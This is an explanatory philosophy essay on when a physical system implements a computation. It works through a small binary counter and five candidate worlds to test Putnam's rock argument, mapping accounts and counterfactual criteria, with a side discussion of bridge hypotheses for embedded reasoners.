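# When a physical system runs a computation: counterfactual and causal-structure tests

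## The question and a small example

Implementation is the relation between a physical system and a computation that the system runs. A laptop implements a spreadsheet program, and a pocket calculator implements a procedure for long division. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1960s about what it takes for this relation to hold. The relation is hard to explain because a computation is an abstract object, which mathematicians can define and prove theorems about without considering any physical system, whereas a laptop is a physical object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this the problem of computational implementation. A related puzzle is what a computer has that a rock lacks.

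### Algorithms, automata and runs

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a person or machine can follow step by step without using judgement. In the 1930s Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and several other logicians each defined this informal idea exactly. Turing used imaginary devices, now called Turing machines, that change symbols on a tape by following finitely many instructions. To the logicians' surprise, all their definitions covered exactly the same functions, which is good evidence that they had captured the idea. Nobody has found a similarly successful definition of what it means for a physical system to run an algorithm.

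Arguments about implementation mostly use a simpler machine, the finite-state automaton (FSA). It has a finite number of internal states, with no structure inside them, and a rule that gives the next state and the output for each combination of state and input. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, but dating from 1993), Chalmers writes a transition as (S, I) → (S′, O′), meaning that from state S on input I, the machine goes to state S′ and produces output O′. The machine table lists all these transitions.

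Take a machine that counts 1s modulo 4, so that after 3 it goes back to 0. It keeps its count in two cells, a high cell H and a low cell L, and each cell holds 0 or 1. The four states 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for the counts 0 to 3. At every step the machine receives an input x, which is also 0 or 1, and updates itself as follows:

L′ = L XOR x

H′ = H XOR (L AND x)

output = L′

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two terms is 1, and AND gives 1 only when both are. So an incoming 1 flips the low cell, and it flips the high cell too if the low cell already held a 1, which is the ordinary carry of binary addition. The output is 1 when the machine has received an odd number of 1s. With four states and two inputs the machine table has eight transitions:

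| State (HL) | On input 0 | On input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00, output 0 | 01, output 1 |
| 01 | 01, output 1 | 10, output 0 |
| 10 | 10, output 0 | 11, output 1 |
| 11 | 11, output 1 | 00, output 0 |

Two features of this small machine cause difficulties. First, the output never depends on the high cell, H, so an observer who sees only the outputs cannot tell what H is doing, or whether it exists. Second, the table and the update rules describe the counter differently. In the table, 00 and 01 are unrelated labels, but in the rules they are settings of a pair of cells that differ in only one cell.

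A run is the one sequence of states that a system actually passes through. If the counter starts in 00 and receives the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, it passes through 01, 01, 10 and 11 and outputs 1, 1, 0, 1. This run uses four of the machine's eight transitions. It does not include the step from 11 back to 00, without which the machine could not count modulo 4.

### Worlds and mappings

A world hypothesis is a complete candidate description of a world, made up of a law and a starting state that together produce a history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* gives an example small enough to work through by hand, in which students sit in a row. The law is that a student will wear a hat in the next class if exactly one of their immediate neighbours is wearing one now. In the starting state, only the middle student has a hat. With seven seats, the first class has a hat on seat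 4, the second has hats on seats 3 and 5, the third on 2 and 6, and the fourth on 1, 3, 5 and 7. Anyone who knows the law and the first row can work out every later row, and changing either one gives a different world hypothesis.

Such a description does not list the algorithms that the world runs, and we cannot identify them from the law alone. The hat rule is one of 256 rules for rows of two-state cells. Matthew Cook proved that another of these, Rule 110, can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given a suitable starting row. Under the same rule, a row of blank cells stays blank forever. Simulating the world on a computer would not show that it runs an algorithm either. People simulate rivers and planetary systems, and it does not follow that a river computes anything.

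To compare a world with an algorithm, we need a mapping, a rule that assigns physical states to the states of the computation. The physics of a circuit uses voltages and the counter's table uses 0s and 1s, so an engineer might count every voltage above some threshold as 1 and every lower voltage as 0. Many physical states must then map to the same computational state, because an ordinary physical description allows uncountably many states and the counter has four.

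Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, separate the interpretation of a system from its implementation of a computation. In a transistor, the engineer's label "1" for a high voltage is a convention, and so is the exact threshold. Whether that voltage opens the gate and so drives the next transistor is a fact about the device that doesn't depend on the labels. Chalmers requires that the causal structure of the physical system mirror the formal structure of the computation, and most of the difficulty is in specifying what "mirror" means.

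So the question is this. Given a law, a starting state and an algorithm, does this world run the algorithm?

The question has to be asked about one algorithm at a time, because a system can run many at once. Chalmers's desktop computer was running a text editor and a clock program, along with the smaller computations that make up each of them, so there is generally no single computation that a system performs. John Searle, a philosopher who rejected the idea of mind as computation, held that there is no objective answer even for a single algorithm. On his view, someone with the right interpretation could treat the wall behind his desk as running the WordStar word processor. Chalmers agrees that our interests determine which computation we ask about, but holds that they don't determine the answer.

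### Who needs an answer

Functionalism in the philosophy of mind is the view that a state counts as a pain or a belief because of its role, meaning what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) compare this to a heart, which is a heart if it pumps blood, whether it is made of muscle or titanium. Computational functionalism is the narrower thesis that these roles are computational. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) states it as the thesis that implementing the right kind of computations is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Chalmers's thesis of computational sufficiency is only that the right computational structure is sufficient for a mind, not that it is necessary. Chandaria and colleagues think that computational functionalism is probably the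 dominant view among computer scientists. Among philosophers it is a mainstream position but not the consensus.

What follows from the thesis that the right computation suffices for a mind depends on what counts as implementing a computation. If the standard is low, the thesis implies that minds are everywhere. Hilary Putnam, who had helped to found functionalism, argued in 1988 that every ordinary open system, including a rock, implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, explains that if Putnam is right, either rocks have minds like ours or the right computation does not suffice for a mind. Ma and Kanai think that arguments of this kind defeat a functionalism that accepts any mapping an interpreter chooses, but not one that requires the organisation to be physically present in the system.

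The opposing case needs an account of implementation just as much. Chandaria and colleagues list three claims that computational functionalism requires: the brain's relevant dynamics are computable, simulating them is feasible on buildable hardware, and the simulation preserves the functional organisation on which mental states depend. Neuroscience and physics bear on the first two. We cannot assess the third until we know when a simulation has the organisation of what it simulates, rather than merely describing it.

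Theorists of ideal reasoning also have a stake in this question. Their standard model comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 described a predictor that guesses the next bit in a stream. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that print bits. A program of length n gets an initial weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more, and the predictor discards any program whose output disagrees with the bits observed so far. Marcus Hutter's AIXI adds actions to this scheme. In both models, the reasoner is outside the world and interacts with it only through a channel for observations and, in AIXI, another for actions.

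Real reasoners are part of the world they reason about. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives two examples in which the standard model fails for such reasoners. The first is a predictor that examines only programs that run for at most t steps per turn. It must itself run for more than t steps per turn to examine them all, so any world containing it does too, and the predictor assigns probability zero to its own existence. In the second example, an agent can freely take one of ten prizes in a box, or get all ten by cracking a code. Cracking the code takes a lot of computation, which produces heat, and a thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. An agent whose model of the world leaves out its own computing cannot foresee this.

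Prediction by an algorithm inside the world it predicts is called naturalized induction. Soares wanted a way to score algorithms at this, as one can score Solomonoff's predictor, but got stuck at an early step. The test should use only worlds in which the algorithm could find itself. Worlds are represented here as programs, and almost all programs do not contain the algorithm, so the test needs a definition of what it means for a program to "embed" an algorithm. Soares reports that intuitions on this point have been hard to formalize. Functionalists face the same question about brains instead of whole worlds. Work on the problem continues. *Embedded Agency* (2019) informally surveys the obstacles for agents that must treat themselves as one more physical system, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies AIXI variants in which the same rules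 that generate the agent's observations also account for its actions.

### Bridge hypotheses and their cost

A reasoner of Solomonoff's kind is outside the world it models, and it can't use the laws of physics alone as a hypothesis. A hypothesis has to predict the reasoner's observations, which may be the pixel values of a camera, and there are no pixels in quantum field theory. The hypothesis also needs rules that pick out the camera among all the matter in the universe and translate the state of the fields there into pixel values. An agent that acts needs similar rules to translate its choices into motor signals. A bridge hypothesis is a statement that links a reasoner's observations and actions to parts of the physical world it models.

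Suppose a reasoner explains its sensations with a physical theory and a bridge, which is a rule linking physical states to sensations. It can make either one simpler by making the other more complex. If it accepts any bridge, it can believe in an absurdly simple universe, such as one containing a single rock, and let the bridge pair each state of the rock with whatever the reasoner happens to see next. If it insists on the simplest possible bridge, it will end up with a physical world made of things shaped exactly like its sensations. The rock universe fits the data only because the bridge was chosen to match them, and a freely chosen mapping from physical states to computational ones raises the same worry.

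Filan (2022), in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, interviewed Kosoy about an alternative that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel. (Infra-Bayesian reasoning uses sets of probability distributions where ordinary Bayesian reasoning uses one.) Kosoy's first objection to bridges is that they are long. Physicists trust Occam's razor because their theories are short, but adding the translation from quantum fields to what an eye sees after a small turn of the head makes the result "monstrous", in Kosoy's word. Each additional bit halves a hypothesis's initial weight, so a preference for simplicity no longer favours the true account of the world as it was meant to.

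I would not put much weight on length alone. The number of mistakes Solomonoff's predictor makes grows only in proportion to the length of the true hypothesis, so a bridge of a few thousand bits adds a few thousand mistakes or so. Practical learners can do much worse. If the only reward in a game comes from typing the right n-bit password, every extra bit doubles the number of passwords to try. Still, two theories of physics that share a camera need the same bits to describe it, and those bits cancel when the reasoner compares the theories.

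This reply does not work for Kosoy's towel example. Someone throws a towel over the camera, and every pixel goes black. The reasoner compares ordinary physics with a rival hypothesis, in which physics is ordinary until all the pixels are black and then the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, changes. A physicist would find the rival preposterous because it makes a fundamental law depend on one camera. But the reasoner states its hypotheses in terms of its observations, and in those terms "all pixels black" is a very short phrase. The rival is therefore only a few bits longer than the truth, and the reasoner has to take seriously the idea that a towel could change the laws of physics. The problem comes from describing the world in terms of the reasoner's observations, not from the length of the bridge, which is the same for both hypotheses.

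A reasoner that defines everything by its own observations also cannot represent events from before its first observation, so it cannot ask where it came from. Yet we accept the theory of evolution partly because it explains how we came to exist.

Kosoy and Appel instead state the hypothesis from a bird's-eye view, with no observer in it, and have the reasoner search for itself. The reasoner knows its own source code. It uses a mathematical operation they named the bridge transform to find where in the hypothetical world that code is running, and it expects to see whatever inputs the code receives there. If the code runs nowhere, the reasoner can more or less ignore that world. This removes the need for a separate bridge, but it requires an exact definition of what it means for a world to run a program. If the definition were so loose that a rock counted as running the reasoner's code on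 every possible input, any world with a rock in it would fit any observation, and the reasoner could never learn anything. If the definition were too strict, the reasoner would dismiss the world it actually lives in.

### Five candidate worlds

The counter is small enough to look for in a few complete worlds. Each of the five worlds below has a deterministic law, lasts for four steps and contains a feeder that delivers 1, 0, 1, 1, one symbol per step. The feeder and its symbols are part of the starting state, so nobody outside chooses the inputs, and no other input ever arrives. Most of the systems in these worlds are small versions of examples in Chalmers's 1996 paper, which include a rock, a machine with a record of all its inputs, a giant lookup table (the philosopher Ned Block's idea) and a videotape of a person's life.

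The first world contains the counter itself: two cells, wired to follow the update rules given above, and a lamp for the output.

The parity keeper has one working cell, P, which starts at 0. On each input x, it updates P to P′ = P XOR x and outputs P′. A tape beside it records every input, but nothing ever reads the tape.

The third world contains a lookup table with a stored output for every input sequence of one to four symbols, which makes 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 entries. The device keeps its place in the table. After the feeder has delivered 1, 0, 1, the device is at the entry for 101 and outputs the 0 stored there. Its builder could have filled in the entries by working through the counter's rules on paper, but the device itself does no arithmetic. After the fourth step it has no entries left.

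The film is a reel of five frames that show the counter's cells and lamp during the run above. The finished reel is part of this world's starting state. A projector advances one frame at each step, whichever symbol the feeder delivers.

The last system is a stone in the morning sun. The feeder's symbols reach it as taps, one for a 1 and none for a 0, while the sun warms it through five temperatures, s₀ to s₄.

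| Step | Input | Counter (HL) | Parity keeper (P, tape) | Lookup table (place) | Film (cells in the picture) | Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 00 | 0, blank | top of table | 00 | s₀ |
| 1 | 1 | 01 | 1, 1 | 1 | 01 | s₁ |
| 2 | 0 | 01 | 1, 10 | 10 | 01 | s₂ |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 0, 101 | 101 | 10 | s₃ |
| 4 | 1 | 11 | 1, 1011 | 1011 | 11 | s₄ |

The counter, the parity keeper and the lookup table all output 1, 1, 0, 1, and the lamp in the film shows the same sequence. The stone has no output unless someone chooses one of its features, such as its temperature, to count as output.

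## Match the states of one run, and why that is not enough

The simplest way to specify "mirror" is to compare the list of states that a physical system passes through with the list of states that the computation passes through. The system counts as running the computation if some mapping turns the first list into the second. Philosophers call this the simple mapping account. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, states it in two clauses. First, there is a way to group the system's microphysical states (its states in full physical detail) into types, and a function that pairs each type with a state of the computation. Second, whenever the system is in a state whose type stands for one computational state, it goes on to a state whose type stands for the computation's next state.

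The account uses only the familiar mathematical idea of a structure-preserving map, and it covers automata, Turing machines and programs. It correctly classifies the counter as running the computation, because the counter's two cells pass through 00, 01, 01, 10 and 11 under the obvious mapping. But it also classifies almost everything else as running the computation.

### Putnam's proof

Putnam proved this in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. The proof concerns automata without input, in which each state has exactly one successor. His example is a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, and he asks whether an ordinary object, such as a rock, implements it between 12:00 and 12:07.

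The proof relies on the principle that an open system is never in the same total state twice, where a total state specifies the system's physical makeup in perfect detail. Putnam infers this from the signals that natural clocks constantly send to every ordinary object through light and gravity. Chalmers accepts the principle for the sake of argument. Signals from several sources might cancel out and return an object to an earlier state, but a theorem about all objects that never repeat a state would still be strong.

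Putnam then divides the seven minutes into one-minute intervals. Let r₁ be the set of total states that the rock passes through from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01. Let r₂ be the set for the next minute, and so on up to r₇, the set for the minute ending at 12:07. No total state recurs, so no two of these sets overlap.

Over seven intervals, the machine has to go through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Putnam says the rock is in physical state a whenever its total state belongs to r₁, r₃, r₅ or r₇, and in physical state b whenever it belongs to r₂, r₄ or r₆. He maps a to A and b to B. Between 12:00 and 12:07 the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the machine's sequence under this mapping.

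The same method works for any other automaton without input. We write down the states it goes through, one per interval, and group together the intervals that have the same label. The principle that the rock never repeats a total state makes this possible. If the rock returned at 12:03 to the total state it had at 12:00, that single state would have to stand for both A and B.

Putnam also wanted to show that being in a causes the rock to go into b. He imagined a mathematically omniscient being who knows that the rock is in a at some moment and knows the conditions at its boundary at that moment. Because physical fields are continuous, this being could work out the rock's exact total state. Given the boundary conditions at later times, it could also work out everything the rock does next. Chalmers objects to the use of the later conditions, because if we are told everything that will act on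 the rock during the next minute, we can predict what it will do, but that doesn't show that being in a causes it to go into b.

### The same proof on the stone

We match the stone's five temperatures with the counter's run by letting s₀ stand for 00, s₁ and s₂ both for 01, s₃ for 10 and s₄ for 11. Unlike Putnam's machine, the counter receives inputs, and the stone's taps can stand for those. The comparison leaves out the counter's output.

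| Step | The stone | Under the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₀, tap, then s₁ | 00, input 1, then 01 |
| 2 | s₁, no tap, then s₂ | 01, input 0, then 01 |
| 3 | s₂, tap, then s₃ | 01, input 1, then 10 |
| 4 | s₃, tap, then s₄ | 10, input 1, then 11 |

Every line in the last column is a transition in the counter's table, so the stone passes. It also passes as a machine that counts down. If s₀ stands for 11, s₁ and s₂ for 10, s₃ for 01 and s₄ for 00, each tap subtracts one. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to label five temperatures with four states. These include every sequence of five states that a four-state machine could go through, so the stone would pass as any such machine.

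The film passes too, since its frames show the right cells in the right order, and so does the lookup table, since it is never in the same place twice. The parity keeper passes only if we include its tape, which nothing ever reads. Its working cell P holds 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 in turn. No mapping from P alone can give the counter's states, because P is 0 both at the start, when the counter is in 00, and after the third step, when the counter is in 10. With the tape included, the device is in a different state at every step, so a mapping is easy to find.

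### The pail and the wall

Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, traces the problem back before Putnam to Ian Hinckfuss. In the 1970s, Hinckfuss pointed out that a bucket of water sitting in the sun could count as having the functional organisation of a human being, if we sort its states suitably. The example is known as Hinckfuss's pail.

Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the text of a 1990 address, claims that his wall runs WordStar because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. Searle offered no proof, but as Shagrir recounts, Jack Copeland supplied one in 1996. Copeland starts with a set of statements that describe a machine's architecture and its algorithm. He then shows that the parts of any object with enough distinguishable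 parts can be labelled so that all the statements are true. Putnam labels total states of the rock, whereas Copeland finds the machine's storage registers inside the object, and his proof lets a register be in different places at different times.

Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably block the result, but that the answer would still depend on an observer.

If the simple mapping account were right, we could not use algorithms to explain what physical systems do. Curtis-Trudel gives the example of a laptop that takes time proportional to n² to sort n numbers. The usual explanation is that it runs selection sort rather than mergesort, which takes time proportional to n log n. But on the simple mapping account it runs mergesort too, and we could conclude this knowing only that the laptop has enough different states. The account is also useless for finding an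 algorithm in a candidate world, since it implies that every world with enough states in its history runs the algorithm.

### Must the groupings be natural?

Putnam's state a seems like a cheat because it groups together whatever physical states the rock was in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes. An engineer's "high voltage" also covers many different physical states, but those states resemble each other. So one reply is to allow only natural groupings.

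Chalmers does not rely on this reply. It is hard to make precise, and he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states. The line would have to be objective to settle whether something has a mind. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, explains why it is hard to draw. A working computer is never in exactly the same microphysical state twice, so if grouped states had to be exactly alike, nothing would be a computer. If they only had to stand for the same computational state, every grouping would pass. We need a standard in between, but "similar enough" does not specify in what respect the states should be similar.

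The reply also fails to exclude some of the cases it was meant to exclude. The temperatures s₁ and s₂ are neighbours, so each state of the counter corresponds to a single band of temperature, which is as natural a grouping as the engineer's band of voltage. The film's grouping is even more natural, because the two frames that stand for 01 are identical pictures. A ban on unnatural groupings would exclude Putnam's rock but not the film. It would exclude the stone only on a longer run, once the count had returned to 00 and the hottest temperature had to share a label with the coldest.

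Schiller proposes a different test, in which two physical states count as the same computational state only if we could swap them without disrupting how the system behaves. The stone seems to fail this test. Suppose it had been at s₂ after the first step, instead of s₁. The sun would then have warmed it to s₃, which stands for 10, but the counter stays in 01 on an input of 0. This is a more promising way to exclude the stone, but it depends on what the stone would have done in a state it was not in at the time, which is not part of the simple mapping account.

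### Do the states change with time?

Another complaint, which Chalmers regards as a misreading, is that Putnam's states vary with time, so that the same physical condition counts as A one minute and B the next. Putnam uses the clock only to pick out the states, much as "the temperature of the stone at noon" picks out a particular temperature, say 14 degrees, which the stone could have again next Tuesday. If the rock ever returned to one of the total states in r₃, it would be in a, whatever the time.

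The complaint is more justified against Copeland's construction, in which the registers do move around the object during the run. Copeland does not accept the resulting labelling as a genuine implementation either. Shagrir reports that one of Copeland's objections is that we can draw up the labelling only after the run.

### Accepting the liberal mapping

Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, keeps the simple mapping account and instead gives up the claim that running the right computation is enough to have a mind. The mathematical theory of computation does not mention causes or meanings, so Schweizer sees no reason to add them for physical systems. On this view, whether an object computes is like whether it is a table. The object has to meet certain criteria, but we choose them. Without the claim about minds, it is not alarming that a bucket of water runs the same computation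 as a brain. A bucket doesn't speak, plan or learn, so a theory of mind has nothing to explain about it.

Schweizer also argues directly that a correct sequence of states is enough. Suppose someone works out 2 + 1 = 3 as a Turing machine would, writing down the whole tape after each step. This produces eleven rows of symbols, and no row causes the next, yet Schweizer counts the sequence as a computation of 2 + 1. In another example, a person follows a rulebook but tosses a coin before each step and obeys the rule only if it lands heads. It lands heads every time, and the person reaches the right answer. Schweizer holds that this person has implemented the procedure, although no law or regularity guaranteed that they would.

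The rows of symbols are not a convincing case, because they only record a run that a person carried out with a pencil, much as the film records the counter. If the rows themselves computed the sum, a photocopy of them would compute it again. The coin case is harder to dismiss, because the person did follow the rules, and it seems odd to deny this because of tosses that never landed tails. Even in this case, the rule determined what the person wrote at each step, which we can't say of the sun and the stone.

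Schweizer's position may protect theories of mind from the bucket example, but it does not help anyone who needs to know whether a particular world runs a particular algorithm.

Curtis-Trudel also accepts the liberal mapping, but makes implementation relative to a labelling. Curtis-Trudel compares this to Gottlob Frege's remark that a pile of playing cards is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs. This does not make counting trivial, because whoever asks "how many?" has a unit in mind. Similarly, Putnam's recipe needs a new labelling for each automaton, and no single labelling makes the rock run them all. Chip designers have good reasons to prefer one labelling, since they built the circuit to keep two voltage ranges apart.

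This is a sensible description of how scientists and engineers work, but it depends on their purposes. A law and a starting state don't include any purposes, so the choice of labelling is still open. The idea does suggest one safeguard, fixing the labelling before looking at the run. We made the stone's mapping by reading off its temperatures afterwards, and it covers only those five. If the stone reached a new temperature, s₅, at the next step, the mapping would not assign it a counter state.

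### A trace is not a machine

Chalmers, building on an observation by Joseph O'Rourke, argues that Putnam matched only a trace of the automaton, meaning the states it goes through on one particular run. Any system that implements the alternating machine and starts in A will go through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. It does not follow that any system that goes through this sequence implements the machine.

The trace of the counter's run covers only four of its eight transitions. It leaves out those from 00 on input 0, from 10 on input 0, and from 11 on either input. If we keep the four that the run uses and fill in the others freely, we can write 4⁴ = 256 different tables, because each missing entry has four possible next states. All of them produce the run 00, 01, 01, 10, 11, including one for a machine that stops at 3 and never goes back to 0. The stone matches all 256 equally well, and so does the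 wired counter if we look only at the states it passed through.

Adding the missing transitions to the definition makes no difference if "whenever" covers only the occasions that actually arise. One such transition rule is that whenever the stone is in the state for 11 and receives a tap, it goes to the state for 00. The stone reaches the state for 11 only at the last step and receives no more taps, so the rule is true only because its condition is never met. Chalmers therefore requires every transition in the table to hold of the system even in circumstances that never occur.

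## Say what would have happened in a deterministic world

Putnam's rock, the stone and the film all passed a test that covered only what they did. Chalmers also asks what they would have done, using a strong conditional. If a system is, or were to be, in a state of one kind, however it got there, it goes, or would go, into a state of the required next kind. A system then implements an automaton without inputs if its physical states map onto all the automaton's states and, for every transition P → Q in the table, being in a physical state that maps to P causes the system to go into one that maps to Q. For automata with inputs, the conditional starts from a state and an input together, and the system must also produce the right output.

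Putnam's rock fails even on the transitions it made. State b includes only total states that the rock actually passed through. If a lorry had driven past at 12:01, the rock would have entered a total state that Putnam's mapping does not cover, so being in a did not ensure that the rock would go into b. Likewise, if a cloud had covered the sun after the second step, the stone would have stayed at s₂, which stands for 01, when the next tap should have moved it to the state for 10.

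The rock also fails on the transitions it never made. Suppose Putnam's machine had two more states, C and D, with a transition from C to D. The rock spent its seven minutes alternating between a and b, so no physical state corresponds to C. We could pick a total state the rock never entered and label it c, but we would have no reason to expect the rock to go from there to anything labelled d.

### The difficulty with determinism

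These judgements are about things that did not happen. In a deterministic world, the law and the starting state determine that the feeder delivers 1, 0, 1, 1, so it isn't obvious what it means to say that the counter would have gone to 10 if the second input had been 1.

*Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016) shows how easily ordinary assumptions about what would have happened lead to a contradiction if determinism is true. Suppose you did not blink just now. We naturally think that if you had blinked, the distant past would have been the same and the laws of nature would still have held. But under determinism, the distant past and the laws entail everything that happens, including that you did not blink, so if you had blinked, you would not have blinked. *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* (Gallow) describes the same conflict for choices. If you had chosen differently,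 it seems that no law would have been violated and the initial conditions would have been the same, but standard theories have to deny one or the other.

To test whether a world runs a computation, we can work out what its law implies for every possible state, start it in a different state, or change one thing partway through its history.

### Every state that the law covers

Chalmers does not need an alternative history, because a deterministic law gives the next state for every possible total state, and most of these states never occur. Seven students, each with or without a hat, can form 2⁷ = 128 rows, and the hat rule gives the next row for each of them. The history that starts with one hat in the middle includes only five of these rows, because nobody wears a hat again after the class in which seats 1, 3, 5 and 7 have hats.

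On this reading, "the counter goes from 01 to 10 on an input of 1" is a statement about every total state of the world in which the cells hold 01 and the feeder is about to deliver a 1. To check it, we apply the law once to each of those states and look at the cells afterwards. We don't have to suspend the law or explain how the world could have got into such a state.

The range of states is enormous and includes some in which a hammer is about to hit the counter. Chalmers says that the conditional should hold in all situations, or perhaps most, and leaves open whether to exclude extraordinary surroundings. We still have to choose in how many situations the conditional must hold.

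### Another starting state

We could instead keep the law and change the starting state. This is easy in the five candidate worlds, because the starting state includes the feeder's symbols. We replace the second symbol with 1 and let the law produce a new history.

In other worlds, this change may bring others with it. Suppose that a single switch in the starting state sets both the feeder's second symbol and the counter's high cell, making both 0 when it is up and both 1 when it is down. If the second symbol is 1, the counter must then start in 10 and will be in 11 when that symbol arrives. We wanted to know what the counter does in 01 on an input of 1, but no starting state of this world produces that combination at that step. If the law makes the feeder deliver a 0 at the second step whatever the starting state, then no lawful history even has a 1 there.

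*Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (Lewis 1979) raises a more general problem. Lewis calls laws deterministic if any two worlds that obey them perfectly and are exactly alike for some stretch of time are exactly alike at all times. In his example, President Nixon never launched a nuclear attack, and we ask what would have happened if he had pressed the button. Any world that perfectly obeys the same laws and in which he presses it must differ from the original world throughout its past, back to the remote past. Small differences tend to grow, so Lewis saw no guarantee that the two pasts would be similar. We could hardly ever work out whether a counterfactual was true if we first had to work out a whole new past.

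Dorr thinks this worry is exaggerated, and argues that history would have been different all the way back, but only in negligible microscopic ways. Our best deterministic theories in physics have continuous dynamics, so two histories will stay as close as we like over any finite period if their starting states are close enough. Small differences can also grow rapidly, so histories that are almost identical up to a certain moment can differ widely soon afterwards. If a roulette ball lands on 7, for instance, then for every other number there should be a lawful history that matches the actual one almost exactly until the spin but ends with the ball on that number.

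Dorr admits there are exceptions. If a big comet had hit Washington yesterday afternoon, it would have had to be on a very different path for weeks, or perhaps years. The reassurance also depends on continuity, which many world hypotheses lack. The smallest possible change to a row of hats is one whole hat. In a world with a great many cells, changing one cell may still be negligible, but we have no guarantee that any small change to the start will produce the input we want.

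### A local edit

We can also keep the actual past, change one thing at the moment that interests us, and then let the system follow the law again. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed the mathematics of causal models, represents a system as a set of variables, each with an equation that sets its value based on other variables. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

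To work out what would have happened if Nixon had pressed the button, Lewis imagines a world with a "small miracle". This world is exactly like the actual one until shortly before Nixon presses the button. Then a few extra neurons fire in his brain, contrary to the actual laws, and everything obeys those laws from then on. Lewis puts the miracle shortly before the event to leave time for the change. Otherwise, if we asked what would have happened had someone struck a match that was actually a foot away from the box, the match would have had to cross that distance instantly.

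Maudlin (2007), in *A Modest Proposal Concerning Laws, Counterfactuals, and Explanations*, which dates from 1989, gives a three-step recipe for finding out what would have happened. Suppose the Hiroshima bomb had contained titanium instead of uranium. We choose a moment around when the plane released the bomb, replace the uranium with titanium in the description of the world at that moment, and apply the laws to the changed description, with the result that the bomb does not explode. Maudlin compares the "if" clause to a command to choose a particular moment and make a particular change there.

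The command can be ambiguous about when to make the change. Suppose a sniper has just killed a politician who was standing two metres north of Sue. Would Sue have died if she had been standing there instead? The bullet hits her if we move her after the sniper fires, but if we move her earlier, the sniper sees that she is the wrong person and adjusts.

What would have happened also depends on which quantities we hold fixed. We can describe Newtonian particles equally well by their masses, positions and either velocities or momenta, where momentum is mass times velocity. If we double one particle's mass and hold its velocity fixed, its momentum doubles, but if we hold its momentum fixed instead, its velocity halves. Maudlin points out that the laws do not determine which to hold fixed.

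The counter has the same ambiguity. Just before the second step, H is 0, L is 1 and the input x is 0. We could replace L with y = L XOR x and lose no information, because L = y XOR x. If we now set x to 1 and hold H at 0 and y at 1, L has to be 0. The counter is then in 00 when the 1 arrives, so it goes to 01 and outputs 1. It also ended in 01 and output 1 in the actual run, so with these variables we would conclude that the second input makes no difference. The original variables seem better because each is the state of one place in the world, whereas no single place holds y. But this is a judgement about how to divide up the world, and the update rules are equally true in either notation.

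A local edit can also create a state that no earlier state could have produced. In the fourth class, seats 1, 3, 5 and 7 have hats. Each hat on an even-numbered seat affects exactly two odd-numbered seats in the next class, so after the first class the number of hats on odd-numbered seats is always even. If we remove the hat on seat 1, three remain, so the edited row could only have been a starting row. The law still determines the next row, in which only seat 2 has a hat.

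A Garden of Eden is a pattern that can occur only as an initial condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on cellular automata, Moore and Myhill proved theorems in the early 1960s about when such patterns exist. They exist in John Conway's Game of Life, where fixed rules determine which cells in a grid are live or dead at each step. Someone who edits a Life world partway through its history may therefore be studying a state that has no possible past. A system might behave correctly in every state that can arise from an earlier one and go wrong only in a Garden of Eden. A test of every possible state would count this against the system, but changing the starting state would never produce the faulty case at a later step.

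Still, the first reading has an advantage over a local edit, which selects only one of the states the law covers. If we hold L fixed when we change the second input, we test the counter's transition from 01 on an input of 1. If we hold y fixed, we test its transition from 00 on an input of 1, and the counter passes that test too, because its table requires it to go to 01 and output 1. Chalmers's conditional covers both states, so we don't have to decide which of them would have occurred.

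### The second input becomes 1

In the candidate worlds, all three readings give the same answer for the counter and the film, provided we use L and x as the variables. After the first step, the counter is in state 01. The second input is now 1 instead of 0, and the later inputs are still 1 and 1.

| Step | Input | Counter (HL), output | Film (cells in the picture), lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 00 | 00 |
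| 1 | 1 | 01, output 1 | 01, lamp shows 1 |
| 2 | 1, not 0 | 10, output 0 | 01, lamp shows 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 11, output 1 | 10, lamp shows 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 00, output 0 | 11, lamp shows 1 |

The counter goes to 10 and outputs 0. The film still shows 01 and 1, because the projector advances one frame whatever the feeder delivers. The changed input also takes the counter from 11 back to 00, a transition it never made in the actual run.

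Like the film, the stone fails. If there is a tap at the second step, the sun still warms the stone to s₂, which stands for 01, but the counter goes to 10. A new mapping can't fix this, because s₂ would have to stand for 01 without a tap and for 10 with one, and the strong conditionals require a single mapping that works in both cases. The parity keeper and the lookup table both output 0 at the second step, as the counter does, so this change doesn't distinguish their outputs from the counter's.

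### Putnam's complaint about vagueness

Putnam considered an objection of this kind in the main text of his book. The objection was that the rock might have gone into state b even if it had not been in state a, so on Lewis's analysis of causation, being in a did not cause it to go into b. Putnam replied that whether such a counterfactual is true depends on which possible worlds are most similar to the actual one, and that similarity between worlds is even vaguer than the notion we are trying to explain.

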